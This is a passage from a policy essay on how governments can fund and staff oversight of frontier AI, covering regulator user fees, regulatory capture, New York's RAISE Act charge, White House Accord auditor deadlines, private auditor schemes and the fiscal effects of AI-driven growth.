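This finding is weak evidence about poor states. The group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, and India's technology industry is far larger than the other two, so the group's results may not describe any of them well. The group also has only 12 ratings in the technical area, one for each country on each of four indicators, so changing a single rating moves the result by 8 percentage points. Qiao and colleagues warn against applying the findings to other countries.

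The method probably exaggerates the gap between rich and poor countries somewhat, because the researchers answered "no" whenever they found no public evidence, and poorer governments may publish less of what they do. The method also credits France, Germany and Italy with EU law. That correctly describes their legal position but doesn't show that their national authorities are ready to enforce the law. The assessment is still more informative than a list of laws, because some indicators require records of real action.

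A poorer state that wrote its own AI Act would have trouble at most steps of enforcement. It would have few people to judge the evidence, and a frontier company that earned little there could leave instead of paying a fine. Many poorer states don't want to risk that. Chatham House finds that they often put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing ahead of independent rules. This is reasonable for a country that might otherwise get neither the technology nor any influence over it.

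Such a state can still set terms for its own purchases, require local banks and hospitals to report failures, and work with its neighbours on tests. It can also use what richer governments publish or require companies to publish. An Ethiopian official, for example, can read for free the safety framework that Californian law requires a company to publish. But California doesn't require the company to test whether its safeguards work in Amharic, and Ethiopia has little power to make it do so.

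## Paying for oversight through company fees and private auditors

A legislature that won't budget enough money for inspectors can charge companies fees to fund the officials who supervise them, or require companies to hire private auditors. The industry pays either way, but fee-funded officials still work for the state, while private auditors usually depend on the companies they inspect for repeat business.

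### Fees for nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has charged the companies it licenses for most of its costs since 1990, when Congress told it to recover nearly all of its budget through fees. Current law exempts some work, such as international activities and preparing rules for new kinds of reactor, so fees cover about 85 per cent of its budget of just over $900 million. A company pays more than $300 an hour when NRC staff examine its application or inspect its plant. The owner of each operating reactor also pays about $5 million a year towards the NRC's other costs.

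Fees haven't protected the NRC's staff numbers, because Congress still decides how much the agency may spend. The NRC had about 4,000 staff around 2010, when it expected a wave of new reactors, and fewer than 3,000 by the early 2020s. Because it bills by the hour, applicants also pay more when a review is slow, on top of the delay. In 2024 Congress passed a law that cut the hourly rate by roughly half for companies applying to build advanced reactors. When a reactor closes, the owners of the remaining reactors have to pay more of the NRC's fixed costs, which led Congress to cap the yearly fee in 2019.

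### Fees for drug approval

The FDA used to take more than two years to approve a typical new drug, and drug companies decided they would rather pay for more reviewers than wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they pay fees and the FDA commits to deadlines, which were at first twelve months for most applications and six for the most important. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Fees from the industries the FDA regulates now provide nearly half of its budget and about two thirds of its spending on human drugs.

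GAO reported in 2002 that the FDA had increased its number of drug reviewers by 77 per cent in the law's first eight years, and that the median approval time had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. A 2003 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of reviewers explained the faster approvals, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for them. Tax funding could have produced the same improvement, but Congress had not provided it.

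The law that let the FDA charge companies for drug reviews also required the agency to keep up its own spending on them, so that Congress could not substitute the fees for tax money. GAO found that the FDA met this condition partly by taking staff and money from its other work. An AI office that charged for pre-release tests might similarly neglect models already on the market.

### Whether fees lead to capture

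Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A rule may be worth a great deal to each company in an industry and very little to each member of the public, so the companies work much harder to shape it. This argument also applies to regulators funded by taxes, but fees might make capture more likely if officials worry about losing the companies' money.

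The best evidence of harm at the FDA concerns its review deadlines. Carpenter and two medical researchers reported in 2008 that companies were several times more likely to withdraw a drug for safety reasons if the FDA had approved it in the last two months before its deadline. The FDA disputed the data, and the corrected estimates showed a smaller effect in the same direction. But faster approval also saves lives. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that the law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000. So the deadlines probably made reviewers less careful but were still worth having. The balance could be worse for AI, where one bad approval might do far more damage than approving one bad drug.

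The companies got those deadlines by bargaining. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry and sends the result to Congress. The FDA now also consults patients' groups, but only the companies pay the fees. The next renewal is due by September 2027.

The NRC has also made at least one decision that looks like capture. In 2001 it let the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio postpone a safety inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials allowed the delay largely to spare the company money. That is evidence of sympathy for the industry, but the NRC would have collected the same yearly fee whether or not it ordered the inspection.

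The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator, is a much clearer case of fees doing harm. Its funding came from fees charged to the savings banks it supervised, and a bank that disliked it could change its charter and pay a different regulator. Washington Mutual supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of the office's revenue from 2003 to 2008. A Senate investigation found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in about five years, but their superiors took almost no formal action until shortly before it failed in 2008. The failure was the largest of any bank in American history, and Congress later abolished the office.

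A frontier AI regulator would depend on even fewer companies. If six of them shared its costs equally, each would supply 17 per cent of its budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. This dependence matters much less if a company can't choose its regulator or avoid paying, so the law should specify who regulates each company and what it must pay, without letting officials negotiate either.

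### What a federal AI fee would cost

A regulator with a budget of $100 million, ten times what Congress gives CAISI, would cost about 0.035 per cent of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025. In practice only the largest developers would pay, because most of that investment went to companies that don't train frontier models. If six of them, including Meta, split the budget equally, each would pay about $17 million, which is roughly what Meta spends on capital investment in an hour.

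The companies could afford this, but an agency can't simply charge them for it. The US Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. A 1952 law lets agencies charge for a service, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that the charge must reflect the service's value to the company that receives it. CAISI could perhaps charge a developer for a test it requested, but charging the whole industry for oversight would be too much like a tax.

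The agency also needs Congress's permission to keep the fees, which otherwise go to the Treasury, and it usually needs permission to spend them. The FDA may collect and spend drug fees only to the extent that yearly spending bills allow. When Congress failed to pass those bills in October 2025, the FDA had to stop accepting new applications that required a fee, even though the companies were willing to pay. Congress can avoid this by making the permission permanent, as it has for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Many legislators dislike that arrangement because it deprives them of a way to discipline an agency. A fee would therefore ease the shortage of money for AI oversight, but Congress could still block the oversight if it opposed it.

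The way a fee is calculated can also cause problems. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide yearly net income for their supervision. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. A cap based on net income would work poorly for AI, since a frontier developer can spend tens of billions of dollars a year without making a profit. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, has no comparable fee for developers of general-purpose models, so taxpayers fund the AI Office's work on those models.

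### New York's charge on large developers

New York has already approved a fee to fund oversight under its RAISE Act. Under the text from the New York State Senate, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must pay "pro rata shares" of the Department of Financial Services' costs of administering the law, including indirect costs. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the fee appeared only in the final version of the act and that California's law has no similar fee.

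The law gives neither an amount nor a formula for the fees. The department has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it can probably set the fees itself. Banks and insurers already pay the department for their own supervision. If the office employed 20 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, and five developers qualified, equal shares would be $1 million each. That is 0.17 per cent of revenue for a developer with $600 million in sales, and 0.003 per cent for one with $30 billion. A charge in proportion to revenue would be fairer to the smaller company, but the largest payer would then supply most of the office's income.

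The penalties are mild for a law that makes payment a condition of doing business. A developer that doesn't file the required statement of who owns and runs it can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. One that doesn't pay its share faces a penalty equal to the amount it owes. A large company is still likely to pay, since the sum is trivial and it wouldn't want to explain a refusal to its customers.

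New York announced the first full-time hire for its AI oversight office in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026)). By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The charge takes effect only in January 2027, so the state presumably had to fund this early work from other sources. Any fee-funded regulator has this problem, because it needs staff before it can collect fees.

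An early draft of the RAISE Act would also have made developers hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, but legislators dropped this before the bill passed. New York therefore relies on public officials funded by a fee, while the federal government has settled for private auditors and charges no fee.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Under the White House Accord of September 2026, each developer is supposed to have four layers of control (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that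 problems get fixed.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
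| Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check that it is keeping to the Accord | End of January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards to audit against. An auditor might spend that month helping to write the standards, and would then be checking its own work. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

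Little is public about how the government will check whether companies keep their voluntary pledges. The White House says each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), so for now the companies review their own compliance. The signatories also agreed to write standards together. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and has told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The pact carries no penalties (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*).

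Some existing law may help. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and its chairman helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). If a company falsely told customers that it complied with the Accord, the FTC might have a case. But someone would first have to discover the lie, and an official can't easily do that without a right to see the auditor's report.

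Auditors have complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers would take its favourable report as approval of the whole system. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, adds that careful firms need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would gain from rules that kept cheaper competitors out. Their argument is still right, because a company that can choose any auditor has good reason to choose a cheap and friendly one.

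### Proposals to license private inspectors

Several proposals would give the state control over who inspects AI developers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) sets one out. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers of the most capable models would also undergo periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by CAISI, and CAISI would receive the findings. CAISI could give grants to new assessors to ensure there were enough. Once it had the expertise, it would also test the most capable models itself before release, though it could only recommend changes.

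Under the same plan, a company could release a model without penalty if CAISI lacked the staff or computing power to finish testing it in time. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI by appropriation, so if Congress kept the budget small, it would in effect exempt companies from testing. By contrast, a drug stays off the market when its review is late, so drug companies have a reason to want a well-funded FDA. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, which would probably end New York's charge without a federal one to replace it.

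The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose delegating more in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide what outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Every AI company would have to choose a licensed regulator, pay for its services and obey its rules. The regulators would compete to find effective, low-cost methods, and could pay salaries that governments can't. A regulator whose clients kept missing the targets would lose its licence.

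Judging private regulators by outcomes could work well for frequent and visible harms, such as fraud. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because the state would have almost no outcomes to count. Suppose a good private regulator allows a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a bad one allows 5 per cent. After five years, the good one has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, and the bad one has a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵). Officials who looked only at outcomes would usually see no difference, so they would have to examine the regulators' methods, which requires understanding the tests.

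Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes "independent verification organisations", which a state would license to certify models. Developers could choose whether to take part, and a certified developer would get some protection in court if its model hurt somebody. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar scheme in 2025 but did not pass that year. The legal protection would encourage companies to join without the state having to set up a new inspectorate. But companies would value this protection whether or not they deserved the certificate, and if a verifier wrongly certified a model, the people it harmed would find it harder to win compensation.

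### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. Governments then gave the ratings legal weight. Banks, for example, could hold less capital against a security if an approved agency had rated it highly.

Charging bond issuers seems to have led credit rating agencies to give higher ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's gave higher ones while only Moody's was charging issuers. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too.

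The damage came from ratings of mortgage securities. A few banks issued these securities in huge numbers and could go to a rival agency if they disliked a rating. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 per cent of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could do little to check the agencies' work. It had approved them for decades without formal power to supervise them. A 2006 law let the SEC inspect the agencies but barred it from regulating their methods, and by then they had already rated many of the worst securities.

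### Aircraft certification at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work. Boeing chose them and paid their salaries, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

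Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. Unlike the SEC, the FAA had all the legal authority it needed, since it could have kept any part of the certification for itself. But it relied on Boeing to point out what was new and dangerous, and had too few engineers to find out independently. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

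Delegation doesn't always fail. The FAA and its predecessor delegated some certification work for decades while flying became far safer, and airlines and manufacturers lose a great deal when an aircraft crashes. In 2020 Congress kept the arrangement but gave the FAA a say in whom Boeing appoints to do the work, banned managers from interfering with those appointees, and restricted the FAA from delegating certification of new safety-critical features until it has examined them itself.

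### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

An experiment in India suggests that the main fault can be fixed. In the state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit regardless of actual emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on a trial in 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

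| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2007 | The issuer | The issuer | Very little |
| Boeing before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Everything, with about 45 people |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | No agreed right to see audits |
| OpenAI's proposal | The developer; CAISI certifies technical assessors | The developer | Technical findings and some models |
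| Hadfield and Clark | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Outcomes and private regulators' work |
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | A common fund | A sample of the measurements |

None of the three AI schemes in the table separates the auditor from the company it audits as thoroughly as the Gujarat trial did. A government could do so by collecting a fee from developers and assigning auditors itself, though it would need a law for that too. AI auditing is also harder than measuring smoke, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about what a model can do, while a second technician can repeat a smoke reading in an hour.

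### How much expertise the state still needs

Officials can keep auditors honest by repeating some of their work. Let *s* be the share of audits that officials repeat, *d* the chance that they recognise a false report when they do, *L* what the auditor loses if caught, and *g* what it gains by pleasing the client. Honesty pays when

*s* × *d* × *L* > *g*

Suppose an auditor gains $2 million from a false report but loses its licence and $20 million of business if officials catch it. If officials repeat a fifth of all audits and recognise 80 per cent of the false reports they check, the auditor's expected loss is $3.2 million and lying doesn't pay. If the officials are less skilled and recognise only 30 per cent, the expected loss is $1.2 million and lying does pay. They would then have to repeat more than a third of all audits to make lying unprofitable.

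Delegation therefore lets a state employ far fewer testers, but they must be just as skilled. The licensing office in the earlier example needed 32 full-time specialists to examine 40 models a year. Repeating a fifth of the audits would take about seven. The state would also need people to license auditors, set standards and follow up incidents. Its staff would also have to examine anything so new that no auditor has a reliable test for it, a task the FAA delegated too heavily to Boeing.

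The United States already uses both company fees and private auditors to oversee company accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, but they also pay a fee to fund the board, which inspects the auditors' work. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025. In 2023 the board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected, though it had picked many of them because they looked risky. Although accountants have had more than a century to agree on what a sound audit is, the board still needs hundreds of experienced staff to find the bad ones.

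## Whether AI will itself ease or tighten the limits on governments

Fees and private auditors would shift the cost of oversight to companies, but they wouldn't change the rest of the public finances, as AI might. AI could raise output and tax revenue, and let a small public office do more work. It could also move income from wages to profits, which governments tax more lightly, and leave more people in need of support.

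### How far growth could reduce deficits

Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, says the AI industry tells Washington that AI will speed up growth, bring in large amounts of tax revenue and make public services cheaper to provide.

CBO expects much less. Its February forecast assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. This would make businesses about 1 per cent more productive after ten years, though CBO calls the projection "highly uncertain" (Bove, 2026, *Before AI gains materialize*). The think tank AEI notes that CBO still expects the economy to grow by only 1.8 per cent a year through 2036, partly because of lower immigration, while the administration expects 3 per cent.

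The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from individual tasks. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that AI could do work that earns 40 per cent of current labour income, and assumes that companies will find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of that work. AI would then affect just under 10 per cent of GDP, rising to about 15 per cent over two decades, and the saving in labour costs on each task would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. The long-run gain in productivity is

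share of GDP affected × saving in labour costs × labour's share of income from those tasks

If labour's share is 60 per cent, the gain is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 3.6 per cent, close to the 3.7 per cent that Arnon projects for 2075. Arnon's projection for 2035 is 1.5 per cent. In a "very preliminary" analysis, Arnon estimates the effect on deficits at $400 billion over the ten years to 2035, less than 2 per cent of what CBO expects the government to borrow in that time.

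Arnon leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on innovation. The savings estimates also come from studies of older tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 23 per cent figure comes from earlier research on computer vision. Current models can do far more, so the estimate is probably too low, but nobody can say by how much.

Other economists have asked what a larger boost would do. The Budget Lab at Yale University modelled five years of 2.5 per cent annual productivity growth with continued full employment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) models a once-in-a-generation productivity shock. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks thirty years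 ahead.

| Estimate | Assumed effect of AI | Result for the budget | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.1 points a year on productivity growth | Already in the official forecast | No published figure for AI after 2036 |
| Arnon | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | Deficits $400 billion lower over ten years | New products and faster innovation |
| Yale Budget Lab | Productivity growth of 2.5% a year for five years | Deficit of 3.7% of GDP in 2035 instead of 6.2% | Help for displaced workers |
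| Harris and colleagues, ordinary boom | A once-in-a-generation shock | Deficit of about 2% of GDP instead of 6% | Costs particular to AI |
| Dynan and colleagues, everyone gains | 0.5 points a year for 30 years | Debt lower by 39% of GDP | Pressure for spending to keep up with incomes |
| Dynan and colleagues, only capital gains | 1 point a year for 30 years | Debt lower by 49% of GDP | Help for people who lose their jobs |

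Harris and colleagues also modelled costs that their ordinary boom scenario leaves out. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might need support, and income might move from wages to profits. Interest rates and defence spending might also rise. Together these could cancel more than half of the improvement, leaving the deficit above 4 per cent of GDP.

### Why growth helps less than it seems to

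In the first scenario of Dynan and colleagues, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, for example, raises the pensions of people who have already retired in line with prices, not wages, so their benefits shrink relative to everyone else's income. Another 7 points come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Only 2 come from higher tax revenue, though most people would expect growth to reduce debt that way.

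Discretionary spending in this scenario falls from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056. Congress could prevent this by letting agency budgets grow with the economy, but it would then lose part of the reduction in debt. Dynan and colleagues think Congress may well do this, because non-defence discretionary spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. A government can't count the whole reduction in debt as money available for AI oversight, because part of it comes from limiting the kind of spending that would fund such oversight.

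In the formula for debt given earlier, growth helps by making *r* − *g* smaller, but CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly as much as it raises *g*. That part of the benefit disappears once the government has refinanced its old debt at the new rates. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if rates didn't rise at all, debt would be lower by a further 12 per cent of GDP after thirty years.

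Even a strong boom would probably not steady the US government's debt without changes to taxes or spending. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone can steady the debt*, reports that growth would have to reach 5 to 6 per cent a year to do so.

### What American productivity figures show so far

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent on average since 1947. Growth is therefore already close to the 2.5 per cent in Yale's hopeful scenario, though it would have to stay there for years to have the same effect.

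These figures can't yet confirm or refute CBO's assumption about AI. The agency's first estimate for the same period, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower. That revision is three times the yearly boost CBO expects from AI.

Much of the improvement also seems to have other causes. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, says the gains so far predate AI. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises a study by Philip Luck of CSIS, who attributes the acceleration since 2022 to companies that kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later managed with fewer. If AI were responsible, investment in equipment should have sped up across the economy, but its growth slowed. Industries more exposed to AI did not improve significantly more than others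 on any of six measures. The San Francisco Fed found that total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively companies used their workers and machines, grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to March 2026.

Luck's study shows that AI had little measurable effect on the whole economy by early 2026. The effect could still grow, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology and the most capable models are only months old. Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost from AI than CBO does, though he doesn't think anybody can know. By the rule of thumb in Luck's study, a forecast that is wrong about yearly productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points will be wrong about ten-year deficits by about $300 billion.

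### When income moves from wages to profits

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.7 per cent, the lowest since that series began in 1947. Over the year, hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 per cent.

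AI probably did not cause most of this fall, for the same reason that it did not cause most of the productivity growth. But it could continue the fall, and governments depend heavily on taxing wages. Officials at the IMF's April briefing warned that AI could erode the income-tax and payroll-tax bases that pay for social programmes, according to the Miami Herald's *The IMF just issued a warning governments did not want to hear*. Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF asked whether present tax systems were "fit for purpose". The rating agency Moody's thinks that lost taxes on labour could equal or exceed AI's gains in other taxes, Bove reports.

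A simple example gives the size of the effect. Suppose that 1 per cent of the $31.9 trillion American economy moves from wages taxed at 25 per cent to profits taxed at 15 per cent. Both rates are illustrative. The yearly loss of revenue is

0.01 × $31.9 trillion × (0.25 − 0.15) ≈ $32 billion

That is a quarter of the cost of an AI programme on Apollo's scale, but less than 2 per cent of last year's deficit.

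Dynan and colleagues also assume a tax rate of 15 per cent on capital income from AI. New investment is taxed at about 10 per cent, largely because of generous deductions for equipment. They put the rate on income from existing assets and unusually high profits at about 28 per cent, counting both the corporate tax and the tax on shareholders' gains. An equal mix of the two gives 19 per cent, which they lower to 15 to allow for evasion.

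The tax rate on the lost wages depends on who loses them. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 per cent in federal taxes, while the average for all households is 20.6 per cent. At the lower rate, the revenue loss in the example would be $18 billion, and if the workers had been badly paid, the government might lose nothing.

Growth can also make up for the shift. The government would recover the $32 billion if AI created another $213 billion of profits (about 0.7 per cent of GDP) taxed at 15 per cent. A boom that went entirely to capital would therefore still raise revenue, but by much less than one that raised wages. In Dynan and colleagues' last scenario, debt falls by 49 per cent of GDP if the gains go to capital alone, and by 94 per cent if the richest fifth receive them as both wages and profits. The Yale group found that with growth of 3.3 per cent a year and a falling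 labour share, federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher, against an expected deficit of $2.2 trillion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

Congress could tax profits more, but the equipment deduction in its 2025 law lowered those taxes. Social Security is the programme most exposed to a fall in wages, because a payroll tax funds most of it. AEI reports that CBO expects its retirement fund to run out of reserves in 2032. A fall in wages would bring that date forward and give legislators another expensive problem to solve before they turned to AI.

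### Support for people who lose their jobs

The hopeful forecasts mostly assume that the government does little for displaced workers. Elmendorf said of this assumption, "That's not what I think would happen as a political matter."

In Dynan and colleagues' third scenario, about 3 million Americans at any time are out of work because of AI, or have stopped looking. The Yale group considered two levels of support, $5,500 a person, which is what the government spends on each unemployed worker, and $42,400, which is what it spends on each retiree (Fortune, 2026). For 3 million people, the first would cost $16.5 billion a year and the second $127 billion, almost the same as the Apollo-sized programme. In Yale's model, AI would not stabilise the debt with either level of support. According to Third Way, the cost of helping workers reduces the improvement in the 2035 deficit from 2.5 per cent of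 GDP to 0.8 per cent.

Paying this support would also take administrative capacity. American unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a limit, for 26 weeks. The state offices that run it struggled with errors and fraud during the pandemic. A scheme only for people who lost their jobs to AI would be even harder to run, because officials would have to decide whether AI had caused each job loss.

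### A fall in AI share prices

Governments collect tax when investors sell shares at a profit and when AI employees receive shares as pay, so their revenue now depends partly on how highly investors value AI. Global "debt-at-risk", the level that public debt could reach in three years if things went badly, is already near 117 per cent of world GDP. The IMF estimates that a 20 per cent fall in American shares, with effects on markets elsewhere, could add 2.4 percentage points to it.

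The end of the internet boom shows how quickly revenue can fall. US federal income tax receipts from individuals dropped from about $1,004 billion in 2000 to $794 billion in 2003, although tax cuts and a recession explain part of that. California's budget is especially exposed to a crash, because the state taxes the capital gains of rich residents at high rates and many of them work in technology. California was also the first American state to regulate frontier AI, and a crash would reduce its revenue just when its AI companies were under the most pressure to cut back on safety.

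### What governments have gained from using AI

AI might make up for a shortage of government staff. McBride (2025) argues in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* that states which rebuild their administrations around AI will make better decisions faster and gain influence over those that don't. He offers no measurements, and existing measurements show mixed results.

Some of the best evidence on whether AI will ease these limits comes from tax collection. Battaglini and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model on the tax returns of Italian sole traders and the results of past audits. They estimated that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with ones the model selected would increase detected evasion by up to 38 per cent. This estimate is based on past records rather than a trial.

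Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing tax audits in Senegal. Inspectors chose half of the country's audits for the year, and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. The formula's audits detected 89 per cent less evasion, and inspectors were less likely to carry them out. The researchers calculated that machine learning would have done only moderately better than the formula, because the inspectors knew things about local businesses that were not in the data. Moody's, citing the IMF, suggests that digital tools including AI could raise revenue by up to 1.3 per cent of GDP in countries with weak tax enforcement. The Senegal results suggest that these countries would need better records first.

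Machine learning could help some regulators choose better where to inspect. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had chosen some workplaces for inspection at random, which allowed Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) to estimate that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces. An AI regulator would have less use for this method because it has only a handful of companies to inspect and no long record of past accidents to learn from.

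Language models should help more with reading and writing, which take up much of a case officer's day. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of their working time, but the trial had no control group. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot over the same period and found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In the tasks it observed, Copilot users wrote some documents faster than other staff but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

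Automation can also spread a mistake quickly. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude calculation, not AI, to demand repayment of welfare benefits from more than 400,000 people who did not lawfully owe the money. Errors could be equally serious in regulatory review, where the FDA gave its reviewers an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. When it announced Elsa, the agency gave examples of time saved but no results from a controlled trial. Some employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist.

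The models in these trials were much weaker than today's, so the time savings would probably be larger now. But part of the work will still need people. Take the earlier example of a licensing office with 32 specialists who examine 40 models a year. Suppose AI makes half of their work ten times faster, such as running tests and reading the logs, and has no effect on the other half. The office then needs

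32 × (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 18 specialists

If companies use AI to develop models twice as fast, the office has 80 to examine and needs 35, slightly more than it started with. It also has to get permission to use the new tools, and that alone could take months in an agency with the security procedures Pahlka describes.

### Supervising AI companies with tools bought from them

The best tools for examining a frontier model are other frontier models, which a few private companies make, so a government agency supervising AI may have to buy its tools from the companies it supervises.

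If officials investigate an AI company using its own model, run on the company's servers, its staff may be able to see which incidents or documents the officials are asking about, and so learn of the investigation. A contract can forbid the staff to look, but officials would find it hard to check whether they had complied.

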